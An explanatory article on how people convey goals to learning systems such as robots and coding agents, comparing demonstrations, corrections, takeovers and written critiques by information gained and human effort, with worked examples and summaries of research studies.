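# Demonstrations, corrections, interventions and critiques: choosing how people tell a learning system what they want

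## Four ways to tell a learning system what you want

Interactive machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer system learns a task from a person. The person can carry out the task while the system records every move, or write down the right action for each step the system took in its own attempt. They can also take over when the system goes wrong, or explain afterwards what was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that one might teach a machine much as one teaches a child, and to John McCarthy, who described an "Advice Taker" program in 1959. The systems taught this way now include robots and language-model agents, which are programs in which a model of the kind behind chatbots runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next.

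The system in training is the *learner*, and whoever gives the feedback is the *teacher*. To explain the other basic terms, suppose an online shop's monthly report shows some orders on the wrong day. A language-model agent gets the complaint and access to the code, and takes 20 steps to produce a fix. In each step it searches the code, opens a file, changes a line or runs the tests. Steps 1 to 5 go well. At step 6 it opens the file that prints the dates, but the fault is in the file that stores them. It keeps working in the wrong file, adds a line that shifts every printed date by a day, and submits this change, or *patch*, at step 20. The report now shows some orders on the right day and others on the wrong one.

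A *state* is the situation in which the learner picks an action. For a language-model agent, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the whole history so far: the original request, every action the agent has taken and everything that came back. The state at step 7 includes the wrong file and the agent's own reasons for opening it. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training means changing that rule. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, from complaint to patch. A *reward* is a number that scores behaviour. Li and colleagues use a reward given only at the end of the trajectory, when an automatic checker gives 1 if the patch solves the task, for instance by passing the relevant tests, and 0 otherwise.

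With a reward of 0, the learner still has to work out which of the 20 steps caused the failure. A reward of 1 can also mislead, because a patch can pass every test and still change more than the developer asked for. In the developer survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% stepped in for that reason while a coding agent was working. The most common reason (65%) was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way.

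### What the person supplies in each case

For a *demonstration*, the person ignores the agent's attempt and fixes the bug from start to finish. They go to the storage file, correct it, run the tests and submit, perhaps in 14 steps. The learner gets 14 states, each paired with the right action. The demonstration doesn't show what to do after opening the wrong file, because the person never opened it.

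With *per-step corrections*, the agent stays in control for all 20 steps, and the person writes beside each one what they would have done. The labels for steps 1 to 5 match the agent's actions. The label for step 6 is "open the storage file". By step 7 the agent is in the wrong file, so the label becomes "leave this file and open the storage file". Nobody carries out that label, so step 8 needs much the same one, and the person never sees where their corrections would have led. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, collects labels like these, retrains the learner on them and repeats.

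In an *intervention*, the person notices the mistake, takes control at step 7, opens the storage file, and then either finishes the job or hands it back. The learner gets the right actions from step 7 onwards, starting from a state that its own mistake led to. It can also infer something from the timing, since people seldom take over when all is well. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that what the agent would have done without the intervention can then only be estimated, since it might have noticed its error at step 8.

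Real attempts are messier than this one. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes the transcript of a takeover during work on yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. The program had a bug that stopped it from skipping files its users had listed to be skipped. The learner opened the faulty file at its fourth step, then spent 25 more steps repeatedly reading slices of that file and two others. The teacher, a stronger model, took over, repeated two of the learner's reads, wrote a short script that reproduced the bug, and went on to fix it. The learner didn't go wrong at any single step, so a method that relies on the teacher to identify the moment things went wrong would have been hard to apply.

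A *critique* comes after the attempt. The person reads the agent's work and writes that the dates are stored wrong, that changing how they print only hides the fault for some orders, and that the agent should look at where the shop saves an order. The comment identifies the error and hints at the remedy, but the learner has to work out which steps it applies to and what actions would satisfy it. Developers routinely do this on GitHub, a site for sharing code, by commenting on a patch so the agent can try again. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) reports a median of two such rounds when developers step in.

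In an *edit*, which is similar to a critique, the person changes the finished patch by deleting the line that shifts the dates and correcting the storage file. The learner can compare its patch with a better one, but it learns nothing directly about how to find the right file.

People who work with coding agents mix these channels. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back with corrections, rejections or reports of failure in another 45.7%. Only about 59% of the code that agents produced remained in what users finally saved; the agents rewrote some of the rest, and users changed or discarded the remainder. The sample leans towards early adopters and a language model classified the messages, so the exact percentages are unreliable,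 but it seems safe to conclude that users push back in words far more often than they interrupt.

### Three questions that separate the channels

| Channel | Whose states do the data cover? | Who is in control? | Action or judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The teacher's | The teacher | An action at every step |
| Per-step correction | The learner's | The learner | An action for every step |
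| Intervention | The learner's up to the takeover, then those the teacher reaches from there | The learner, then the teacher | Actions after the takeover, with an implied judgement on what came before |
| Critique | The learner's | The learner | A judgement, perhaps with advice |
| Edit | The learner's finished output | The learner until it finishes | A better result, without the steps that lead to it |

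Ratings (a score for one attempt) and pairwise preferences (a choice of the better of two) are thinner signals, useful here mainly for comparison.

A learner gets information about its own mistakes only if the data cover states that it reaches itself. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, make this distinction between feedback on behaviour the person has observed and feedback on behaviour they imagine, and they class demonstrations as imagined. A demonstration need not relate to anything the learner has done or is likely to do.

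Control matters most where mistakes are hard to undo. A programmer can throw away a bad patch, but a robot's failed attempt can damage an object. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that a failed attempt can also leave the robot stuck in a position its plan did not allow for. With per-step corrections, the teacher has to watch the failure happen or label a recording of it.

On the last question, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes feedback on *how to improve* from feedback on *how well* the learner did. An action is feedback on how to improve. It gives the learner more information about the policy the teacher wants, but it requires more of the teacher, who has to know the right action. Many people can see that a report has the wrong dates without knowing which file to open. Critiques can provide either kind of feedback,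 since "the dates are wrong" is a judgement and "look at where the shop saves an order" comes close to specifying an action.

The research literature uses these words inconsistently. Najar and Chetouani complain that the field has no agreed vocabulary, and they themselves use "critique" for a plain evaluation of an action, with no explanation. The "corrections" in the title of the paper by Lauffer and colleagues are takeovers, which the table lists under interventions.

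### Copying, and where it breaks down

The simplest use of demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the learner to predict the action the teacher took in each recorded state. This is a routine prediction problem, but difficulties arise when the learner acts on its predictions. Suppose it has studied a thousand bug fixes by people who know their code well. It will match them on most steps, but eventually it will open a wrong file, and hardly any of the recordings contain a state like that. Its next choice is then a guess. A bad guess leads to a state even less like the recorded ones, and by step 15 the recordings may be no help at all. This mismatch between the states seen in training and those the learner reaches by its own actions is called *covariate shift*. Data collected in states the learner itself reached are called *on-policy*. Per-step corrections and interventions are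 attractive largely because they supply on-policy data with the right action attached.

A language-model agent can drift in its own words as well as in the code, because everything it writes becomes part of the next state. Lauffer and colleagues measured this drift on ten bugs, comparing two learners trained by behaviour cloning with the stronger model they had learned to copy. They converted the history at each turn into a long list of numbers that roughly captures its content, then measured how far the learners' histories were from the teacher's. The gap dipped slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing, while random subsets of the teacher's own attempts stayed close to one another throughout. This is good evidence that cloned agents drift from their training data, but weaker evidence that the drift causes their failures, because the measure doesn't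 distinguish mistakes from harmless differences in working style.

### When the teacher is a model

The stronger model in that experiment was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no person gave any feedback. Researchers often use artificial teachers for practical reasons. Li and colleagues train on 2,338 tasks and ask the teacher for an action in every state that an attempt passes through. At 20 steps a task, one pass would need about 47,000 labels. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also argues for artificial teachers because feedback from people becomes impractical over thousands of images and experiments with people are hard to reproduce exactly. People also answer late and contradict themselves, which makes it hard to tell whether the method or the teacher caused a disappointing result.

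Removing those nuisances also removes information that someone choosing a channel needs. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) compared demonstrations and per-step corrections with and without them in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. In a simulated grid world with a perfect, computed teacher and a learner flexible enough to represent the teacher's policy, the two methods worked equally well. Random errors in the labels slowed learning with both, but they still worked equally well. Then ten students taught a real robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student trained it once with 60 demonstrations, and once with 20 demonstrations followed by 40 of the robot's own attempts, which the student labelled afterwards from video. The robots succeeded about 60% of the time when trained on demonstrations alone and about 40%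 when trained on the mix.

The task and the learner had changed along with the teacher, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the people. Some of it probably arose because a half-trained robot gets into awkward positions where the right action is harder to learn. In a follow-up test of the people themselves, five of the students steered the robot by hand and then tried to give the same commands through the labelling screen. The two sets of commands correlated at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement. The students knew what they wanted the robot to do but could not convey it accurately through the labels. Random errors tend to average out with enough data, but errors introduced by the interface may not.

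Experiments with model teachers also tend not to test whether the teacher notices that help is needed. Lauffer and colleagues switched from learner to teacher at a random turn, whether or not anything had gone wrong, whereas a person has to watch the agent and realise that it is lost. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory for user corrections with simulated users working from written profiles of their preferences, including conditions and exceptions. Few real users could produce such a list. And a model's actions show how that model would fix the bug, which may not be how the shop's developers want it fixed. Results from model teachers are best read as showing how well a channel can work when the teacher is tireless, consistent and clear about the goal.

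### Information, human cost and failure modes

Three criteria apply to every channel. *Information* is how much a piece of feedback narrows down the policies the teacher might have in mind. "Open the storage file" at step 6 rules out every other action in that state, while a reward of 0 rules out only one full sequence of 20 steps. *Human effort* includes time, concentration and skill. Metz and colleagues, who list seven qualities of good feedback, count the knowledge a task requires as part of the effort of giving feedback. Only a programmer could demonstrate how to fix the shop's bug, but anyone who reads the report could complain about the dates.

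*Failure modes* are the ways a channel can go wrong even when the teacher means well. A demonstration may never visit the wrong file, a label may misstate what its author would have done, and a takeover may come ten steps late. A critique can be clear and correct and still have no effect. Zhou and colleagues took past corrections from real coding sessions, wrote them out as rules and gave six models the full set before new tasks. The models complied in 55% of the checks, compared with 32% when they had no rules.

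## Estimating how much each channel tells the learner

To measure how much information a piece of feedback carries, researchers need a list of the teacher's possible goals and a model of how a person with each goal would behave. They have developed two approaches. One measures how far a single piece of feedback shifts the odds between possible goals. The other counts how many attempts a learner may need before it has nothing left to learn.

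### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat whatever a person does to guide a robot as a choice from a set of options. The person's goal is a *reward function* r, a rule that scores every trajectory. The better an option scores, the more likely the person is to pick it:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option the person picked, and the sum runs over every option c′ they could have picked. The number β, the person's *rationality*, measures how reliably they pick the better option. They choose at random when β = 0 and almost always choose the best option when β is large. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by showing that, if all we know about a person is how far their choices fall short of the best on average, it describes those choices without assuming anything more.

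The option set depends on the channel:

- For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have carried out.
- For a correction, which here means a physical push on a moving robot, it contains every push they could have given at that moment. Each push stands for the path the robot would follow if its planned route bent smoothly through the new position.
- For a switch-off, it contains two options: press the button or leave the robot alone. Pressing it stands for the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and leaving the robot alone stands for the trajectory it had planned.

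The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability it gave each goal beforehand by the probability that a person with that goal would have given this feedback, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

### A robot, a carpet and a push

Suppose a household robot can cross a carpet or take a detour around it. Crossing scores 0 if the owner wants speed and -3 if the owner wants to spare the carpet, while the detour scores -1 either way. The robot considers the two goals equally likely, and β is 1. It sets off across the carpet, and the owner pushes it onto the detour.

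An owner who wanted speed would do this with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁰ + e⁻¹), or about 0.27. An owner who wanted to spare the carpet would do it with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁻³ + e⁻¹), or about 0.88. The probability that the owner wants to spare the carpet rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. A second push on another day would raise it to 0.91.

The owner's inaction is informative too. If the owner watches the robot cross and doesn't intervene, the probability of "speed" rises to 0.86, a bigger shift than the push produced. But a robot that also takes silence for approval when the owner is in another room will become confident without evidence.

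Now suppose the owner demonstrates how to cross a room that has no carpet. The short route then scores 0 and the long one -1 under both goals. Whichever route the owner takes is equally likely under either goal, so the probability stays at 0.5, even after a thousand such demonstrations. A robot trained on them by behaviour cloning would learn to cross that room perfectly, but it would walk over carpet in other rooms.

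So a demonstration can specify every action without revealing the goal. Feedback conveys a goal only in situations where the possible goals call for different actions. In code, for example, if a bug is in the file that prints the dates, a developer who wants the report to look right will make the same fix as one who wants the records to be right. Their fixes would differ for a bug like the online shop's, where the fault is in storage. A robot that merely copies the push, by contrast, learns what to do at only one spot on one floor. It has to infer the reason for the push before it will go round carpets in other rooms.

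Jeon and colleagues draw a similar comparison on a small grid with a rug, where the person may care about avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a target. From a preference between two routes that both end at the target, the learner can learn about the person's priorities for the rug but not for the target. The same is true of a push, because every bent path still ends at the target. The learner can learn about the target from a demonstration, because the person chose to go there when they could have gone somewhere else.

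People seem to behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), participants moved across a grid with coloured tiles, either to do the task or to show it to a learner who was unsure about the colours. Those showing the task visited a wider variety of coloured tiles. They also revisited squares more often, 1.4 times on average compared with 0.1. A learner that infers goals can use these repeat visits as information, but one trained by behaviour cloning will just copy them.

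### What the learner has to assume about the person

The figure of 0.77 depends on β and on the option set, and the learner can be wrong about both.

If the owner is so erratic that β is really 0.1, the push should raise the probability only to 0.54, but a robot that assumed a β of 3 would raise it to 0.95. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in simulations that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, because the learner became confident in conclusions drawn from the person's mistakes. They recommend measuring β. In their experiments, they gave the person four known goals, asked for five pieces of feedback on each, and fitted β to the answers.

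Their results also undermine any fixed ranking of the channels. Demonstrations were more informative than pairwise preferences when β was high but less informative when it was low, even though both channels had the same β. Jeon and colleagues had earlier let a simulated learner request whichever of the two would narrow down the goal most, and it did best by asking for demonstrations first and preferences later. That order is reasonable if the teacher is competent but can be wrong if the teacher is error-prone.

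The option set is harder to measure, since it includes things the person didn't do. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. If a robot assumes the shopper compared both packs, it will infer a preference for flashy wrapping and high prices. In the carpet example, suppose a chair blocks the way across and the robot hasn't detected it. The detour was then the owner's only option, so the push gives no information about the carpet, but the robot's estimate still moves to 0.77.

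Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on small simulated grids. The median loss was zero, because the mistaken belief usually led to the same route. Losses were large when the person lacked the best option and the robot's idea of their options overlapped only partly with the real ones. They could be ten times the worst loss in the milder cases, and in the extreme the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. A developer who doesn't know that the storage file exists poses the same problem, because they will fix the dates where the program prints them, and a learner may conclude that they prefer cosmetic repairs.

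Adding a channel also changes the option set. Suppose the owner has only an off switch, and standing still scores -2 under either goal. Switching the robot off raises the probability of "spare the carpet" to 0.86, more than the push did, because the owner accepted a greater loss to stop the robot. If the owner could also have pushed the robot onto the detour, and the robot counts all three options together, switching it off raises the probability only to 0.73.

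Jeon and colleagues call the person's choice of channel a *meta-choice*. In their simulations, a learner that took the unused channel into account formed better beliefs about the goal if the person had chosen the channel sensibly. When the simulated person chose at random, the learner did worse by treating the choice as meaningful. This is a risk with real people, who may press the off switch because it is the only control they remember.

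### Counting the attempts a learner needs

Critiques fit this scheme awkwardly, because nobody can list everything a critic might have written. Jeon and colleagues restrict the options to instructions that suit the task. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) includes a "descriptive" type in which the person assigns a number to a kind of state and action. Both are far more restricted than a free-form comment such as "look at where the shop saves an order".

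*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) does not use the option set. Its learner makes an attempt, receives a comment in words and never sees the reward. The learner keeps a collection of *hypotheses*, which are written descriptions of the task, each complete enough to determine how well any attempt would score. A *hypothesis verifier* compares a hypothesis with the comment on an attempt and returns 0 if the two are compatible, or a penalty of up to 1 if they are not. A hypothesis that passes may still be false. For example, a player who bets on heads and hears "match" can rule out the hypothesis that the coin always lands tails, but the coin could still be fair or biased.

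Their measure of difficulty, the *transfer eluder dimension*, is the length of the longest series of attempts in which every attempt could surprise the learner. Each attempt is followed by a comment, and a new attempt could surprise the learner if two hypotheses both fit all the earlier comments but disagree about how well the new attempt will score. When the dimension is small, a few comments settle everything that matters for the reward.

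Xu and colleagues work this out for a learner that must find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, with S candidates for each step, and succeeds only if every step is right. The table gives their result for four kinds of feedback, then the figures for S = 10 and L = 20. The last column applies the first approach to the same problem. It shows how many *bits* of information the learner can expect from its first attempt if all the chains are equally likely. One bit halves the number of possibilities.

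| Feedback on each attempt | Order of the dimension | With S = 10 and L = 20 | Bits from the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | S^L | 10²⁰ | Less than 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Place of the first error | S × L | 200 | 0.5 |
| Correction of the first error | L | 20 | 3.7 |
| Full demonstration | Constant | 1 | 66 |

If the feedback is only pass or fail, learning a chain of 20 steps with ten options each is like guessing a 20-digit code, and each failure eliminates one of 10²⁰ possibilities. If the feedback also locates the first error, the learner can work through the chain in order, with at most nine failures per step, or 180 in all. If it also supplies the right step, each failure settles at least one position, so 20 failures are enough. A demonstration shows the learner the whole chain.

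By far the largest jump is from the first row to the second. On this account, a critic who can say where an attempt first went wrong makes a hopeless search manageable, even if the critic has no idea how to fix the mistake.

### How far the ranking holds

The ranking counts exchanges between teacher and learner and ignores how much the teacher has to supply in each one. A demonstration of this chain contains 20 actions, each worth 3.3 bits. A correction contains one action and its position, together worth 3.7 bits. The two are therefore about equally informative per action the teacher supplies. But if the learner already gets 19 of the 20 steps right, one correction completes the chain, while a demonstration repeats 19 steps it already knew. This comparison doesn't account for how long a person takes to produce either one.

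The order of the rows also depends on the critic stopping at the first error. If the critic instead marks every wrong step, without saying what would be right, the learner can try a new candidate in all the unsettled positions at once. It then needs at most nine failures, fewer than the 20 it might need with corrections. Xu and colleagues give a version with two candidates per position, in which one fully marked attempt reveals the whole answer. This approach only works if the critic can judge each step independently. In the online shop, the agent opened the wrong file at step 6 and nearly everything after that was wasted, so marking the later steps would add little.

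A more serious limitation is that the theory covers one fixed problem, which the learner attempts repeatedly. A demonstration ranks highest because it contains the answer to that problem. Someone training a coding agent wants it to fix the next bug, and the fix for this bug may reveal as little about the next one as the walk across the bare floor did about carpets. The model also has no states that follow from a mistake, as Xu and colleagues make clear by comparing it to repeated single choices. Covariate shift therefore can't occur, so the model leaves out the main weakness of demonstrations.

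The guarantees also assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, that the learner can interpret the comments, and that the comments are *unbiased*, meaning that on average they fit the true hypothesis at least as well as any other. Occasional misreadings average out. But if the verifier is consistently off by a small amount Δ, the guarantee weakens by a term of order √Δ that further feedback doesn't remove. Human critics' comments are probably often biased. Someone who wrongly believes that the fault is in the printing file will blame that file after every attempt, and more comments from them will make the learner more certain of the wrong hypothesis.

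Two papers also give reason to doubt that the gap between pass-or-fail and step-by-step feedback is usually so large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses a learner that judges whether a chain of reasoning is sound. For a chain of 20 steps, labelling each step cuts the number of examples the learner needs by a factor of only about 6.7. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from a total score for each attempt is no harder than learning from a score for each step, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

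The proof requires good *coverage*, meaning that the recorded attempts must include, often enough, the states and actions that the policies under consideration would reach. The hidden chain is about the worst case for this condition, since random guesses almost never get 20 steps right in a row. An agent that already completes a fair share of its tasks comes much closer to meeting it. Knowing where it went wrong should still save that agent some attempts, but the reduction would be far smaller than from 10²⁰ to 200.

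Experiments suggest that step-level feedback helps in practice. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) trained models to judge solutions to mathematics problems, using between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. Labels on each step produced better judges than labels on whole solutions at every amount of data. A larger model supplied the step labels, so we can infer little from this about what people can do. Jia and colleagues suspect that any such gap comes from shortcomings in the training algorithms, and that the overall scores already contained the information. The distinction hardly matters to someone choosing a channel now, because they have to use existing algorithms.

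Xu and colleagues also tested an algorithm built on their theory. In it, a language model proposes several hypotheses, scores each one's best action under all the others, and takes any action they agree on. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the algorithm scored higher at Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did with a single line of reasoning. The feedback came from the game software and its form didn't vary within a game, so the experiment supports considering several interpretations of a comment but doesn't test the ranking. The theory also doesn't prove that a high dimension makes a problem hard. If the feedback names the best action, the dimension can be infinite even though the learner needs only one comment.

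### Showing and telling between people

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) compared two of these channels directly in *Show or Tell?*, with people as both teachers and learners. Pairs played an online game in which the learner had eight seconds to steer a character around a screen and pick up objects. Each object's value depended on its shape and colour, but the learner could not see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or played the round again while the learner watched.

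When the teachers could see everything, the two channels worked about equally well, with mean scores of 100 for chat and 98 for demonstration. When teachers could see what each object was worth but not its shape or colour, the mean score was 105 for demonstration but only 59 for chat. People who played with no teacher also averaged 59, so the chat messages did not help. These teachers could not describe an object as a "pink circle", so they sent messages such as "top left corner is the best", which were no use in the next round.

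Learners in the first comparison had equal scores but learned different things. Demonstrations gave learners a rough idea that circles were good. Only learners who had chatted with a fully informed teacher gave the right weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape.

A larger follow-up by Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), also called *Show or tell?*, varied how complicated the rule was. The objects had three features (colour, shape and fill), and learners had to say afterwards which of the eight possible kinds were good. Among 208 pairs, language conveyed the rules better than demonstration, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple, such as "triangles are good" when only certain triangles were. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers could not see the features.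 Learners again did much worse when these teachers used language, but not when they demonstrated.

These results reverse the top of the ranking by Xu and colleagues because the task was different. The learners faced a new arrangement of objects every round, so they needed the rule, which one sentence could state but no single replay could show. Similarly, "keep off the carpet" states a rule that even a thousand walks across a bare floor can't convey. Teachers also left a good deal of information out of their demonstrations. In the second experiment, 75% of them collected the highest possible score with none of the deliberate signalling that Ho and colleagues observed, which was easy for them but left the learner to work out the reasons.

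The results also suggest that a critique, however expressive language is, can convey only what the critic can see and name. A shop assistant who can see the report but not the code is like the teachers who saw values without shapes. The assistant can point to particular orders with the wrong date but can't name the part of the program that causes the error. One of the teachers who couldn't see features did type out the value of every object in every round, which shows that the channel could carry the information, but hardly anyone else used it that way.

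*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern with artificial agents that had to invent their own signals. Demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones, and language was more robust to incompetent teachers. This makes it less likely that the human results are a quirk of how people use English.

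All of these experiments, though, were about which things are valuable, which sentences can express well. How hard to grip an egg is harder to put into words. Sumers and colleagues point out that people still teach sport, dance and medical procedures largely by showing, even though all three have extensive vocabularies.

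## Estimating what each channel costs the person

The counts in the previous section weight every exchange between teacher and learner equally, whether it takes the teacher ten seconds or an hour. A channel that needs ten times as many exchanges can still be the better choice if each one is quick enough. But published figures often leave out much of what people do.

### What to count

Demonstrations take longer to produce than their recordings last. In *Zetta-RSR*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 600 demonstrations in which people steered a robot through everyday tasks such as placing a pen and throwing away rubbish. The recordings last 24 hours in total, but people spent 64 hours producing them because they also had to prepare the scene and deal with failures. On average, a demonstration lasted 2.4 minutes and took 6.4 minutes to produce.

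Time spent watching is even easier to miss. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator supervised 1,009 attempts by a robot and took over when it failed. The operator's share of control generally fell during training, but the operator still had to watch every attempt. If someone supervises 100 two-minute attempts and takes over in ten of them for 30 seconds each, they steer for 5 minutes and watch for 195. A log of steering time alone would understate their total time by a factor of 40. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that total oversight can grow while takeovers become rarer, because people spend more time on demonstrations, labels and audits.

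The time a task takes doesn't always reflect the mental effort it requires. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people took 136 seconds to judge a pair of spoken answers and 79 seconds to judge a written pair, yet rated the two tasks equally difficult. Metz and colleagues note that volunteered feedback demands more attention than requested feedback, because people also have to notice when to give it.

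A person's skill affects both their hourly rate and how much useful feedback they give per hour. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in early, and they often sent the robot on detours, while experts waited until it met an obstacle and then guided it clear. Even people familiar with steering robots can make poor corrections. In *Q-OIL* (2026), such people chose a better action than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Equipment can cost a lot for robots, which may need a steering rig, and little for written feedback.

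Finally, errors can cause damage or extra work. Some happen during teaching, as when a robot knocks an object off the table, and others are missed because the teacher was in a hurry. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts with the same AI-written brief. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second saves 28 minutes only if nobody has to deal with the wrong figures later.

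Lijo turns this into a break-even repair time by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. If a quicker method saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix. The same calculation applies to replacing careful critiques with a quick thumbs up or down.

### An experiment on four kinds of feedback

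Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared the burden of different channels. They recruited 150 people online and kept the 144 who completed the study properly. Half worked on a game in which a lunar lander has to touch down upright between two flags, and half worked on one-word captions for photographs. Everyone answered five questions for each of the four kinds of feedback, and the experimenters balanced the order so that practice or tiredness would not favour any one kind.

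| Type of feedback | Lander game | Captions | Place in participants' preferences (lander, captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander with the keyboard | Type a caption | 1st, 3rd |
| Categorizing | Give one flight a thumbs up or down | Give one caption a thumbs up or down | 3rd, 1st |
| Sorting | Choose the better of two flights | Choose the better of two captions | 2nd, 2nd |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a flight with a slider | Mark on a grid the parts of the photograph that best justify a caption | 4th, 4th |

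In both tasks, evaluating took the longest, and participants rated it the hardest, most frustrating and most needlessly complicated. Showing was among the easiest. In the lander game, people were more confident in their demonstrations and their thumbs up or down than in their answers to the other two kinds of question. In the captioning task, they were most confident when they typed their own captions.

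One measure, reaction time, did not match these ratings. During every task, participants also had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions are supposed to mean that the main task takes up more of a person's attention. In the captioning task, people reacted fastest while evaluating, which would make evaluating the least demanding of the four. In the lander game, they reacted more slowly while showing than while categorizing.

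Koppol and colleagues suggest that people had more opportunities to respond to the circle because evaluating took so long. It may also matter that the lander keeps falling while the player looks away, whereas a slider or grid stays where it is. If so, the ratings measure how tiresome a task is overall, and the reaction times measure how well a person can attend to something else meanwhile. The ratings would then matter more when people are hired to give feedback all day, and the reaction times when the teacher has to supervise a second robot at the same time.

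The researchers had expected feedback to become harder to give as the number of possible responses grew. The other three types fit this pattern, but demonstrations were easy to give even though they have the most possible responses. A player steering a lander doesn't consider every possible flight before pressing a key. This ease is useful because a choice from a large set of options can also give the learner a lot of information.

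The result is much weaker evidence against critiques, because no participant wrote one. Someone who thought "it came down too fast" had to express this indirectly, by choosing the start and end of the best part of the flight. Both tasks were also easy to demonstrate, because the game had only four commands and almost anyone can name what is in a photograph. The online shop's bug, by contrast, is easier to complain about than to fix. The experiment didn't cover per-step corrections or takeovers, and five questions per type are too few to show what happens after several hours.

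### When the pleasanter channel isn't the better one

Koppol and colleagues measured how people felt about giving feedback but didn't train a learner on it. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues did both in *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (2023). Their participants taught a real robot to play cup-and-ball, in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. Some participants gave each attempt a star rating, and others chose the better of two attempts. The robot learned faster from the choices, but the participants' experience of the two systems didn't differ significantly.

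The two kinds of feedback went to different learning algorithms, which could have explained the gap. But in a follow-up study, the researchers attributed the gap to how well people taught. A satisfaction survey would have missed this difference, so it can't replace a test of what the learner has learned.

Comparisons between demonstrating and other channels are similarly mixed. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 11 people defended a simulated airport with five drones, first by controlling the drones themselves and later by stepping in to correct a trained system. They reported less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when correcting. But correcting wasn't noticeably faster, as each round took 30 to 40 minutes for 30 to 40 attempts. Everyone had also practised by demonstrating first. The system they corrected already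 won more often than they did, and correcting a learner that fails constantly could be far more tiring.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, to compare two groups of 12 people. One group chose between pairs of robot movements, and the other demonstrated by moving the robot's arm by hand. Physical demand scored 3.8 for choosing and 31.7 for demonstrating. Overall workload scored 17.4 and 24.2 respectively, a difference that could easily be chance, and the scores were almost equal without the physical part. Choosing would probably lose most of its advantage if people gave demonstrations by typing at a keyboard. People also found the work less demanding when the robot told them which aspect of the task it was unsure about.

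### Recorded times and pay for work on language models

Few papers on language models report how long people take to give feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports this for summaries of Reddit posts, and *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports it for long answers about documents. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), people judged a model's feedback on stories and wrote feedback of their own. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) timed experienced programmers as they reviewed code. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, gives times for doing a task and for assessing a model's version of it.

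| Work | Time per item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two summaries | 61.5 seconds | *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* |
| Write feedback on a summary | 182.5 seconds | *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* |
| Write an ideal summary | 195.5 seconds | *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* |
| Judge feedback on a story and write a short comment | 82.3 seconds (median) | *Help Me Write a Story* |
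| Choose the better of two long answers | 419 seconds | CH-Wang and colleagues |
| Do the same, and mark good and bad passages with reasons | 455 seconds | CH-Wang and colleagues |
| Write a critique of a program | About 50 minutes (median) | McAleese and colleagues |
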